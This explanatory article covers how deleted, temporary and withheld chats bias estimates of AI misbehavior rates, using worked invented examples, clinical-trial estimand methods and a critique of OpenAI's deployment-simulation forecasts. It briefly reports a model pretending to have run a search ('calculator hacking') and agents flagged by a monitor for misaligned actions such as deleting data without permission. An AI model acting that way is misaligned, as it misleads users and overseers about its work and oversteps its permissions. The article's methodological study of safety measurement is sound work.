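# Informative missingness in AI safety logs: estimating how often models misbehave when the records are incomplete

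## What it means for safety records to be missing because of the harm

AI companies estimate how often their models misbehave by grading samples of the conversations that people have with them. The estimate can cover only conversations that still exist when the company draws the sample. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller a child can take, and the answer gives a dangerous dose. The parent spots the mistake, stops trusting the product and deletes the chat. If the company samples from stored chats, it can't find that answer. Most users who got a good answer had no such reason to delete their chats. When this happens across a large service, harmful answers make up a smaller share of the stored chats than of all the chats people had.

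Statisticians call records informatively missing, or "missing not at random", when the reasons they are missing are tied to the unseen outcome itself, even after accounting for everything observed. This can happen in clinical trials, where the patients who stop coming to appointments may be the ones the drug isn't helping. For AI developers, the affected number is the misbehavior rate in production traffic, meaning conversations and tasks from real use of a released model rather than from tests.

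### How a misbehavior rate is made

To estimate how often a model misbehaves, a developer takes a random sample of logged conversations and gives each one to a grader, a person or model that checks the transcript for a given misbehavior. The observed rate is the number of conversations flagged divided by the number read. Because this rate is usually tiny, developers tend to report it per 100,000 conversations.

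In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sampled ChatGPT conversations and had graders built on GPT-5 Thinking check the last assistant turn in each for 20 kinds of misbehavior. For GPT-5.4 they used about 700,000 conversations from two weeks in March 2026. They found unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 turns, compliance with requests about non-violent crime in 11.4, and fabricated facts in 322.3.

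The self-harm figure works out at roughly 26 flagged turns among 700,000, so a small number of deleted conversations could change it substantially. If users had deleted one such conversation for every one they kept, and little else, the real rate would have been about twice the published one. This example is hypothetical, and OpenAI has reported no such pattern. The sample also leaves out temporary chats, business accounts and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, among others. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their rates as most representative of a "filtered slice" of traffic.

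Other researchers state the same limit on their results. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) sampled 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, from users who had agreed to share data for research. It does not estimate how much risk its checks missed among users who had not agreed.

### Rubin's three kinds of missingness

Let Y = 1 if the model misbehaved in a conversation and Y = 0 if it did not. Let R = 1 if a usable record of the conversation is available and R = 0 if it is missing. Every conversation has a value of Y, even if no one can still find out what it was. Let X stand for whatever the company knows about every conversation, including those with missing records, such as the topic or the type of account.

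The usual classification, from *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), sorts missing data by what the chance of R = 1 depends on.

Records are missing completely at random when their absence is unrelated to their content or context. For example, a failing disk might erase one in ten stored conversations, regardless of what they contain. The chance that R = 1 is then the same for every conversation. The surviving records are a smaller random sample of the original traffic, so the observed rate is right on average.

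Records are "missing at random" when whether they are missing depends only on observed data. Suppose people who share a laptop with their family delete half of their chats about medical conditions and a tenth of their other health chats, regardless of how good the answers were. The name is confusing because the losses differ by topic, but within a topic, a harmful chat is as likely to survive as a harmless one. If R = 1 means that a chat survives, Y is whether it was harmful, and X is its topic, then P(R = 1 | Y, X) = P(R = 1 | X).

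Missingness is informative when that equation fails. The parent who deletes a chat because of the dangerous dose is an example. Harmful chats are then more likely to be missing than harmless ones on the same topic from the same type of account.

The same deletions can be missing at random or informative, depending on what the company keeps. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* that statisticians define "missing at random" relative to a particular set of variables. If the company deletes transcripts based on their topic but keeps the topic labels, the transcripts are missing at random. If it erases the labels too, it can no longer adjust for topic. Because some topics are riskier than others, the missing chats then differ from the stored ones in a way the company cannot correct for, which makes the missingness informative.

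### Why a pooled rate can be wrong even when data are missing at random

Even when records are "missing at random", the gaps are not safe to ignore when calculating a crude pooled rate (all the flagged conversations divided by all the graded ones, across all topics).

The share of conversations rated high-risk can vary greatly by topic. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and used a Gemini model to score the safety of the 15,555 conversations about health. The model rated 8 to 12% of general health-information conversations high-risk, depending on the country, compared with 40 to 48% of conversations about a medical condition and its care.

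Suppose, using invented numbers close to those, that a service has 6,000 general health conversations, of which 10% are high-risk, and 4,000 about medical conditions, of which 45% are. The true rate is then 600 + 1,800 = 2,400 high-risk conversations out of 10,000, or 24%. Users delete a tenth of the general conversations and half of those about conditions, regardless of the answers. The logs now hold 5,400 general conversations, 540 of them high-risk, and 2,000 about conditions, 900 of them high-risk. The pooled rate is 1,440 out of 7,400, or 19.5%, which is almost a fifth too low even though nobody deleted a conversation because of a bad answer.

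In this case, we can easily correct the estimate by computing the rate within each topic and weighting each topic by its share of the original traffic, which gives 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 45% = 24%. This requires a count of all conversations by topic, including deleted ones. It also requires the deleted conversations within each topic to resemble the stored ones, which is a much stronger assumption because we can't test it with the stored conversations.

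### The true rate, the missing share and the relative rate

Call the fraction of all conversations that have no usable grade the missing share, m. (For now, suppose that every available conversation gets a grade.) The true rate is a weighted average of the rate among available conversations and the rate among missing ones:

P(Y = 1) = (1 − m) × P(Y = 1 | R = 1) + m × P(Y = 1 | R = 0)

This calculation requires no assumption about why records are missing. The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) starts from the same average for patients and notes that the trial data contain no information about the last term, the average outcome among patients whose outcomes are missing.

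Now define the relative rate, k, as the misbehavior rate among missing conversations divided by the rate among observed ones. Replace the last term with k times the observed rate, take out the common factor, and the identity is:

true rate = observed rate × [(1 − m) + m·k]

The bracket equals 1 + m(k − 1). If nothing is missing, or if missing conversations are just like the observed ones (k = 1), it equals 1 and the observed rate is correct. Otherwise the size of the error depends on m and k together. A developer can estimate the observed rate by grading and can work out m by counting, if it kept count. It has no such access to k. (The identity also takes the grader's verdicts as correct, and k has no value if the observed rate is zero.)

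In an invented example, a service handles 1,000,000 conversations and the model does something harmful in 200 of them, a true rate of 20 per 100,000. Records survive for 90% of the harmless conversations and 50% of the harmful ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Available (R = 1) | 100 | 899,820 | 899,920 |
| Missing (R = 0) | 100 | 99,980 | 100,080 |
| All | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |

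If the company grades every available conversation without error, it finds 100 harmful ones among 899,920, an observed rate of 11.1 per 100,000. Among the missing conversations, the rate is 100 in 100,080, or 99.9 per 100,000. So k is about 9, m is about 0.1, and the bracket is about 0.9 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. Multiplying 11.1 by 1.8 gives the true rate of 20 per 100,000.

The value of k is 9, although harmful conversations were only five times as likely as harmless ones to go missing (50% against 10%), because k compares the rate of harm among the missing conversations with the rate among the surviving ones. Each group contains 100 harmful conversations, but the missing group is about one-ninth the size, so its rate of harm is about nine times as high. It is easy to confuse the two ratios. Using the deletion ratio of 5 in place of k in the formula would give a corrected rate of 15.6 per 100,000,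 which is still well below the true rate.

Missingness is informative if k still differs from 1 after the comparison has adjusted for everything observed. Before that adjustment, a k different from 1 does not prove it, because observed factors alone can produce the difference. In the invented health example, 960 of the 2,600 deleted chats (36.9%) were high-risk, against 19.5% of the stored ones, which gives a pooled k of 1.9. Topic explains all of that difference, since k was exactly 1 within each topic.

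### Why the logs cannot show which kind of missingness they have

The company in the earlier example has 899,920 available conversations, 100 of them harmful, and 100,080 missing ones. If 11 of the missing conversations were harmful, k is about 1 and the true rate is 11.1 per 100,000. If 100 were harmful, the true rate is 20 per 100,000, and if none were, it is 10. The files in the company's database are identical in all three cases, so no test on them can show which one is true.

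According to the National Research Council, "The data can never rule out an MNAR mechanism," where MNAR means missing not at random. *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations* (2021) cites a 2008 proof by Molenberghs and colleagues that for every model in which data are missing at random, there is another in which they are not, and the two give the observed data exactly the same probabilities. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) adds that any pattern of observed data has some missing-at-random explanation. A model's good fit to the logs is therefore no evidence that records are missing at random, or that they are not. Extra assumptions about the shape of the model can sometimes distinguish the two, but those assumptions cannot be confirmed from the logs.

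Agreement among methods that assume data are missing at random is not evidence that the assumption holds. Mathur and colleagues explain that such estimators all approach the same value as the data grow, whether the assumption is true or false, provided they add no restriction that conflicts with it. For example, a team could reweight the stored conversations to match the original mix of topics, then try multiple imputation (filling in each missing outcome several times from a statistical model). Under those conditions, the two estimates would converge even if records were missing because of the harm.

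Only information from outside the available records could settle the matter, such as some of the missing conversations or a defensible limit on k. Without either, a developer can still compute bounds on the true rate or find the tipping point at which its conclusion would change.

### Why a larger sample does not help

Most error bars on published rates cover only the uncertainty from random sampling, which shrinks as the company grades more conversations. Informative missingness affects the pool those conversations are drawn from, so the error it causes stays the same size however many the company grades.

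Suppose the service in the invented example were much busier, with the same proportions and plenty of stored conversations to sample. A sample of 50,000 would contain between five and six harmful conversations on average. The estimate would center on 11.1 per 100,000, with an approximate 95% interval from 1.9 to 20.4, which just includes the true rate of 20. With ten times the sample, the estimate would still center on 11.1, but the interval would run from 8.2 to 14.0, well below the true rate. Another tenfold increase would narrow it to between 10.2 and 12.0. The company would have spent a hundred times as much on grading and become very confident in an estimate that is still far too low.

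The same caution applies to claims about what a sample could have detected. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that a behavior with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000. This is correct for the pool the sample comes from. But if a behavior upset users so badly that they deleted the chat every time, it would never appear in a sample of stored chats, however large.

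Lenders have a similar problem because they only learn whether someone repays a loan if they lent to that person. Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, showed that error rates computed from such records without correcting for the missing data do not approach the true rates, no matter how many records there are.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out the exact size of the error. For any average taken over recorded cases, with f as the share of the population recorded (here 1 − m):

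observed average − true average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across the whole population, and ρ is the correlation between the outcome and being on record. In the million-conversation example, ρ is about −0.019, the square root is 0.33 and σ is 0.0141. Their product is −8.9 per 100,000, which is the gap between 11.1 and 20. A correlation of −0.019 would pass for no relationship in most research, but harm is so rare in this example that a correlation of that size makes the recorded rate almost half below the true rate.

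Meng also converts such errors into an equivalent sample size. By that measure, grading all 899,920 available conversations is about as accurate as grading 25,000 drawn at random from the full million, including the deleted ones. Meng used a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and responding. He calculated that, with a correlation of that size, answers from 1% of eligible US voters, about 2,300,000 people, would give about as accurate an estimate as 400 answers from a true random sample.

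He called this the big data paradox, and others have since observed it in practice. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccine uptake in India with official records. Both surveys overestimated uptake. The larger one, with a median of 25,000 respondents, had an average error of 37%, and the smaller one, with 2,700, had an average error of 14%. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), on the 2024 US election, shows that in a close race, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size if the share of people recorded and the correlation both stay fixed. If a chatbot service grew while its users kept the same deletion habits, its observed rate would stay just as wrong but look increasingly precise.

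### When the bias runs the other way

So far the missing conversations have been the worse ones, and there is some reason to expect that. Researchers at OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood had soured were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. If annoyed users also delete more chats, k will be above 1, but the study covered only stored conversations, so it doesn't show whether they do. Public datasets probably also leave out more of the worse conversations. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of chats that users had published as links, warns that people likely share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable.

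Harm can also make a record more likely to survive, because someone whom a chatbot has harmed may keep the conversation as evidence for a complaint or lawsuit. People also remove chats for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answer, so a good answer to an embarrassing question may go missing too. In a small study of students, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), three participants mentioned using temporary chats and two mentioned removing chat histories to protect sensitive information.

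Donated logs give the clearest sign of a reversal. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) collected chat histories from 237 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, who agreed to donate them when asked. People with higher well-being were less likely to donate, so logs collected this way may over-represent users who were doing badly, along with any harm the chatbot did to them. But donating a history is different from leaving a chat undeleted, so the result shows only that a reversal is possible, not that it happens in a company's own logs.

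Missing records are not always skewed toward good or bad outcomes. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) describe customer ratings in which people with very good or very bad experiences are most likely to respond, so ratings of ordinary experiences are more often missing.

To see the reversal in numbers, take the same million conversations, 200 of them harmful, but suppose users keep 95% of the harmful ones and 80% of the harmless ones. The company then holds 190 harmful conversations among 800,030, an observed rate of 23.7 per 100,000, compared with a true rate of 20. Here m is 0.2 and k is about 0.2. Twice as many conversations are missing as in the first example, but the estimate is much closer to the truth, so the missing share alone is a poor guide to how large the error is.

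## Defining the quantity and counting what is missing

Before counting the missing conversations, a developer has to decide which conversations the rate should cover and what unit to count. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI measured a self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000 assistant turns, or replies. Suppose, for illustration, that every conversation had ten replies. If no conversation had more than one flagged reply, 37 of every 100,000 conversations would contain one. If the flagged replies all came from conversations where every reply was flagged, only 3.7 would.

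For Signals, its dataset on how people use ChatGPT, OpenAI samples messages uniformly, whereas an earlier study sampled conversations and then picked one message from each. OpenAI notes that some of the reported shares differ as a result, because long conversations count for more when every message has the same chance of selection.

### Estimands

Drug trials have long faced this kind of ambiguity, and the standard way to handle it now comes from ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), usually known as E9(R1). ICH is the international council through which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules. The FDA published the US edition as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021).

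An estimand is the exact quantity a study aims to estimate. In a clinical trial, its definition specifies the treatment, the patient population, the variable measured in each patient and the summary that combines those measurements. For a chatbot, the treatment is a particular model with its system prompt and safeguards. The population might be all consumer app conversations in March, the variable might be whether a fixed grader flags dangerous medical advice, and the summary might be the rate of flagged conversations per 100,000. The clinical trial guideline E9(R1) is mainly about comparing treatments, but FDA notes that its principles also apply to single-arm trials and observational studies, which are closer to a developer grading its own logs.

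The estimand also has to account for intercurrent events, which happen after the start and change the outcome's meaning or prevent it from being observed. A patient may stop taking the drug, add another one or die. A chatbot user may quit, or the company may ban them. E9(R1) describes five strategies for such events, each of which answers a different question.

In this invented example, the company can see every conversation, so nothing is missing. On one day, 100,000 people start using a chatbot. Over the next four weeks, 80,000 keep using it, and 800 of those get at least one harmful answer. The other 20,000 leave after exactly two weeks, 18,000 because they quit and 2,000 because the company bans them. Among those who leave, 600 get a harmful answer before leaving, and another 200 return on new accounts and get their first harmful answer in week three or four. Of the people who quit, 1,100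 blame a bad answer, although the grader found nothing harmful in their chats.

| Strategy | Question about the chatbot | Invented result per 100,000 users |
|---|---|---:|
| Treatment policy | How many people get a harmful answer within four weeks, whether or not they leave? | 1,600 |
| While on treatment | How many get one before they leave? | 1,400 |
| Composite | How many get one before they leave, or quit over a bad answer? | 2,500 |
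| Hypothetical | How many would have got one if nobody had left? | about 1,500 or 1,980 |
| Principal stratum | How common are harmful answers among people who would stay? | 1,000 |

The treatment-policy figure needs follow-up after people leave, so the company would have to link new accounts to old ones. If it stopped watching when people left, it would have to guess about the rest. FDA warns that it is often implausible to assume that people who stopped treatment had the same outcomes as those who carried on. (People who never come back get no more answers, so they add nothing to the count.)

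Harm that occurs while people are still using the service is much easier to count, because the logs up to their departure are enough. But a model that drives people away quickly has less time to harm them. If the people who left had done so after one week, and only 300 of them had received a harmful answer by then, the figure would fall from 1,400 to 1,100 without any improvement in the model's answers. The FDA therefore advises reporting both this kind of estimate and how long people stayed.

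A composite counts the event as part of the outcome. In a trial, a patient who stops a drug because of its side effects may count as a treatment failure. This avoids assumptions about what happened afterward, but it changes what is measured. In the example, 1,100 of the 2,500 failures are people whose chats contained nothing that the grader considered harmful. A company could also count deleting a chat right after an answer as a failure, but the failures would then include many people who only wanted privacy.

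The table gives two figures for the hypothetical strategy because the result depends on the risk the leavers would have faced in weeks three and four. Of the leavers, 19,400 had not yet had a harmful answer. At the same risk as the people who stayed, about 97 of them would have got one, for a total of about 1,500. At their own earlier risk of 3% per fortnight, 582 would have, for a total of about 1,980. Some hypotheticals are more useful than others. The FDA doubts the value of asking how patients would have done if they had kept taking a drug that was making them ill, but accepts that regulators may want to know how a drug would perform if no rescue medication were available. The equivalent for a chatbot is how often the model would help people with crimes if the company banned nobody, which is worth knowing if the bans might fail.

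A principal stratum is a group defined by what people would do under each treatment. *What Makes a Sensitivity Analysis?*, a post on the statistics blog Less Likely, describes a trial that randomly assigned 67,800 men to be invited to an ultrasound scan or not. Of those invited, 20% declined. The main analysis estimated the effect of being invited, and another estimated the effect of the scan on men who would have followed their assignment either way. The two results can differ and both be right. In a study of only one chatbot model, the people who would stay with it are those who did stay. If the study compared two models, the stratum would be people who would stay with either, and nobody can observe the same person's first month with both.

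The results in the table range from 1,000 to 2,500, although they all describe the same people and the same model. A company that saw the results first could pick whichever strategy suited it, so it should choose beforehand, as the FDA asks of clinical trials. It can use different strategies for different events, such as the "treatment policy" strategy for bans and the "while on treatment" strategy for quitting.

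### Deleting is different from quitting

Deleting a chat removes the company's record of an answer the model has already given, whereas quitting prevents later conversations from taking place. The FDA similarly distinguishes withdrawing from a study, which causes missing data, from stopping a treatment, which is an intercurrent event. It defines missing data as data that would be meaningful for a given estimand but were not collected.

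The missing share depends on the estimand. If the company wants to measure harm before users leave, it should not count the conversations that leavers never had as missing. If it wants to know what would have happened had everyone stayed, it has to estimate outcomes for all of those conversations. Closing an account can cause both problems, because the user stops chatting and the company may also erase their earlier chats.

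To tell these cases apart, a company needs to know why each record is missing. The FDA recommends planning to collect reasons, and gives the example of a patient first listed as lost to follow-up who had stopped taking a drug because it didn't work. A chatbot company could keep similar information without keeping any text. It could add one to a counter whenever a conversation starts, and record the date and type of loss whenever one disappears. Without the counter, it may later be unable to tell how many conversations there were.

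### A flow account for conversations

Reports of clinical trials usually include a diagram that follows participants from recruitment to analysis, with the number lost at each step and the reason. A developer can do the same for conversations, starting with all of them and then counting those stored, those eligible for sampling, those sampled and those graded. The losses along the way fall into five states:

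- **Never stored.** The company keeps no copy. Under OpenAI's zero-data-retention deployments, for instance, OpenAI says that content stays on infrastructure the customer controls.
- **Deleted.** The company had a copy and erased it. OpenAI schedules a deleted ChatGPT conversation for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons.
- **Withheld from analysts.** A copy exists, but the people estimating the rate may not use it. ChatGPT users can opt out of having their chats used to improve models, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, and OpenAI does not use content from its business products or its API for that purpose by default.
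- **Unreadable.** Analysts may use the record, but part of it is garbled, redacted or in a format their software can't process.
- **Ungraded.** The conversation was in the sample, but the grader returned no usable verdict.

The same conversation can fall into several of these categories, such as a chat in a business account that the user also deleted. The company should assign it to the first category that applies, so that no missing conversation is counted twice. It should also give the date it drew the sample, because a sample drawn a day after the conversations will include chats that are gone a month later.

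An invented flow account might look like this:

| Step | Conversations left | Lost at this step | Reason |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| All in the target population | 10,000,000 | | |
| Stored at first | 9,600,000 | 400,000 | Never stored |
| Still stored on the sampling date | 9,000,000 | 600,000 | Deleted |
| Open to analysts | 6,500,000 | 2,500,000 | Withheld |
| Eligible | 6,000,000 | 500,000 | Unreadable |
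| Sampled | 200,000 | 5,800,000 | Left out at random |
| Graded | 196,000 | 4,000 | Ungraded |

The largest loss in the table is the 5,800,000 eligible conversations left out of the sample. They were left out purely at random, so the 200,000 sampled conversations can stand in for them, and the omitted ones don't count toward the missing share, m. The sample represents 60% of all conversations, and 98% of sampled conversations have a usable grade, so the grades represent 0.60 × 0.98 = 58.8% of the target population and m is 41.2%.

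If the grader flagged 49 conversations, the observed rate is 25 per 100,000. The previous section gave a formula for the true rate with a single relative rate, k, for everything missing. With a flow account, each state can have its own share and its own relative rate:

true rate = observed rate × [(1 − m) + m₁k₁ + m₂k₂ + … + m₅k₅]

In this example, deleted chats make up 6% of the total. If they were five times as likely to be harmful as the graded ones, and all other missing conversations were like the graded ones, the bracket would be 1.24 and the true rate 31 per 100,000. A company that knew only the overall m might apply the factor of five to everything missing and estimate a rate of 66 per 100,000. But most of the missing conversations come from people who opted out or have business accounts, and there is no obvious reason for their chats to be five times as likely to be harmful.

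### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation shows how much of a flow account an outsider can fill in from a detailed published study. Its purpose is to predict, before a new model is released, how often that model will misbehave. Williams and colleagues pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and graders then measure the rate of each known kind. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the two sets of rates.

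The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026: 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, the team finalized its forecasts before looking at the real outcomes.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time when the real rate of a misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's older approach tests models on difficult prompts that had caused misbehavior before, and it covers only some categories. In those categories, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and the older approach in 7. Across 60 pairs of a model and a misbehavior, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5.

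The simulation did less well against the simplest forecast, that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, it beat that forecast in 11 of 20 categories but did no better overall, partly because many of the rates had barely moved. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

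### What the forecasts were checked against

These results show how well the simulation predicts the rate in OpenAI's filtered logs. The predictions and the real rates both come from traffic that passed the same filters, so they could match closely even if both are inaccurate for the conversations left out.

Deletion could even make a good forecast look bad. In an invented example, a service has 1,000,000 one-question chats, and 1,000 of them contain a question that is hard to answer safely. The old and new models each fail on a random fifth of the hard questions and on no others, so the true rate for both is 20 per 100,000. Users delete half of the chats in which the model failed, and no others. The old model's logs still contain 900 of the 1,000 hard questions. The new model fails on about 180 of them in simulation, which gives a forecast of 18 per 100,000. After release, users delete half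 of the new model's 200 failures, so the rate in its logs is 10 per 100,000. The forecast was close to the true rate, but it would look almost twice too high when checked against the logs.

Simulation does better here because users never see the simulated replies, so they can't delete chats because of them. This protection is only partial. If both models failed on exactly the same questions, the old model's users would already have deleted half of the chats that could reveal the new model's failures, and the forecast would also be 10. Williams and colleagues do not discuss deleted chats, so we can't tell from their results whether either effect occurred.

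### Filling in OpenAI's flow account

For GPT-5.4, the paper by Williams and colleagues supports the following flow account:

| Step | Published count | Reasons given for losses before this step |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | Not published | |
| Stored | Not published | None given |
| Eligible | Not published | User does not allow use of data for model improvement; Temporary Chats; employee, Enterprise, API and Codex traffic; file attachments |
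| Sampled | About 700,000 | Uniform random draw of user messages |
| Graded | Not published separately | None given |

The paper lists its exclusions clearly but gives no count for any of them, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out m from it. Suppose harmful replies on self-harm were twice as common in the missing conversations as in the graded ones. The overall rate would then be 4.4 per 100,000 if a fifth of conversations were missing and 5.9 if three-fifths were, compared with the observed 3.7. Both shares are hypothetical, and the published figures are compatible with either.

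Whether an exclusion counts as missing data depends on what the rate is meant to measure. If the target is ordinary consumer use of ChatGPT, traffic from employees, the API and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is outside the population and belongs in a separate estimate. If the target is everything GPT-5.4 does, all of that traffic is missing. Chats from consumers who opted out are missing in both cases, as are consumer chats with attachments, which the team excluded because its software could not process them. People who upload a medical scan or a contract may well want a different kind of help from people who only type.

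The exclusions could also bias some rates upward and others downward. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* leaves out enterprise and Codex use and says that it therefore probably underrepresents business and technical work. A safety sample with the same gap probably overstates how often self-harm comes up across all of a model's traffic, because people rarely raise it in a company workspace. The same sample could understate how often the model claims to have finished a task when it hasn't, so applying a single correction to all 20 kinds of misbehavior would be a mistake.

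The measurement window for GPT-5.4 opened seven days after release and closed two weeks later, so the rate also excludes anyone who tried the model, disliked it and quit within the first week. In the terms of E9(R1), the estimand is closest to "while on treatment", with the first week left out.

The paper also does not specify whether its sample included chats from users whom OpenAI banned. OpenAI's other work excludes them. For Signals, OpenAI removes deleted conversations and everything from deactivated or banned accounts, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* also leaves out banned users. This exclusion matters little in a study of what people use ChatGPT for, but it could remove many of the most important cases from a safety estimate, since someone banned for planning a fraud may first have got the model to help. If the safety sample excluded banned accounts, the published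 rate of 11.4 per 100,000 for helping with non-violent crime would be too low, perhaps by a lot.

OpenAI has also applied the method to coding agents, where it is harder to keep a usable record. Williams and colleagues tested it on about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees, sampled only from runs for which they had the full state of the code. Later, for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reran 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex. Its monitor flagged seriously misaligned actions in 34 of them with GPT-6 Astra and 73 with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A task qualified only if the agent had used at least one tool and OpenAI could recover both the conversation and the state of the files the agent was working on (its workspace). If an agent had damaged its workspace earlier in a task, that task might be harder to recover, and deleting data without permission is one of the actions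 the monitor looks for. A flow account for these tasks would need the number that failed each condition, with unrecoverable workspaces counted separately from tasks that used no tools.

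## Deleted chats, temporary chats and zero data retention

Some conversations are missing from the record because people delete them, use temporary chats, stop OpenAI from using their data or close their accounts. Others are missing because businesses sign contracts under which the provider never stores their text. How each choice affects a misbehavior rate depends largely on whether the person making it had already seen the model's answer.

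### What OpenAI keeps, and for how long

The rates for GPT-5.4 came from ChatGPT, so OpenAI's retention rules determine which answers were still there to grade. The company set them out in OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), last updated on October 22, 2025:

| Product | Who decides | What OpenAI does |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | The user | Takes a deleted chat out of the account at once and erases it within 30 days |
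| ChatGPT Team | Each user | Erases deleted and unsaved chats within 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu | The workspace's administrators | Keeps chats for as long as they choose, and erases deleted ones within 30 days |
| API | Mostly OpenAI's fixed schedule | Removes prompts and answers from its logs after 30 days |
| API with zero data retention | The business customer, by agreement | Never logs prompts or answers |

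The 30-day periods can be longer if the law requires it or, for consumer chats, for security reasons. Closing an account has the same effect as deleting every chat in it.

The API's fixed deletion schedule distorts an estimate the least, because it removes good and bad answers alike. A team that draws its sample within 30 days loses no records to it. Exceptions to the schedule could cause more distortion. If a company erased most old records but kept those involved in security investigations, anyone who later sampled the remaining records would greatly overestimate the rate of misuse.

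### Choices made after the answer

Users delete a chat after seeing the answer, so the answer can be their reason for deleting it. This can push the relative rate, k, above or below 1. Like the parent who deletes the dangerous dose, someone who has talked the model into explaining a fraud may want to get rid of the evidence. In both cases the logs understate the harm. But a user who never notices that the model made up a fact has no reason to delete the chat. Someone whom the model has flattered into a bad decision may even keep the chat because they enjoyed it, so k could easily be below 1 for misbehavior that users like.

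People also delete chats for privacy. In *For Survivors Using Chatbots, ‘Delete’ Doesn’t Always Mean Deleted* (Torek, 2025), a technology-safety specialist describes survivors of domestic abuse who ask chatbots about restraining orders, shelters and custody. Advocates often tell them to avoid leaving digital footprints. Someone who lives with their abuser may have more reason to delete a good answer than a bad one, since it is more dangerous to be caught with a detailed plan for leaving than with a refusal.

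Closing an account removes a user's harmless chats along with any harmful ones, so the company can count many more lost chats than if the user had deleted only the harmful ones. In an invented example, a service has 10,000,000 chats, 3,000 of them harmful, for a true rate of 30 per 100,000. A thousand of its users have had 100 chats each, and exactly one of each user's chats is harmful. The table shows what happens if these users all delete only the harmful chat or all close their accounts.

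| | Missing chats | Missing share (m) | Relative rate (k) | Observed rate per 100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Delete the harmful chat | 1,000 | 0.01% | about 5,000 | 20.0 |
| Close the account | 100,000 | 1% | about 50 | 20.2 |

The observed rate is a third too low in both cases, although the share of missing chats is a hundred times larger in one than in the other. A company can therefore substantially underestimate the rate even if it loses only one chat in 10,000.

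### Choices made before the answer

Users choose a temporary chat before the model answers, so their choice can depend on what they plan to ask but not on how the model responds in that chat. Someone who wants help with a crime may prefer a temporary chat, as may someone embarrassed about a medical problem. If the model sometimes helps with crimes, the stored chats will probably understate how often it does so. It is much harder to guess whether they understate or overstate how often the model makes up facts. Topic labels would help correct the estimates, but two people can ask about the same drug with very different intentions, and those intentions may have led only one of them to choose a temporary chat.

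Opting out of data use applies to a whole account until the user changes the setting. The people who opt out could be disproportionately those who are careful about privacy or who use ChatGPT for confidential work. They might ask riskier or safer questions than average, so leaving out their chats could bias an estimate in either direction. Some may also opt out because an earlier answer alarmed them. Opting out does not by itself delete the text, so a later audit could check it if the company's promises to users allowed that.

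Retention choices in business contracts depend least on any single model answer, because an administrator or legal department usually makes them, often long before an employee types a prompt. The bias then comes from the kind of work the customer does. A hospital's traffic may contain more chances for a dangerous medical mistake than ordinary consumer chats, while a bank's may contain fewer conversations about self-harm. A customer planning misuse would also have a reason to request zero data retention, so that nobody at OpenAI could read its prompts, but OpenAI offers it only to eligible customers.

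### When the text is gone but a verdict remains

Under zero data retention, a conversation can have a safety verdict even though its text isn't kept. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 19, 2026) explains that automated systems still assess each interaction individually. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives a signal about the type of activity involved, but its staff can't see the prompt or the answer. As an exception, OpenAI does keep images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report them. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* notes that consumer plans are not eligible for zero data retention.

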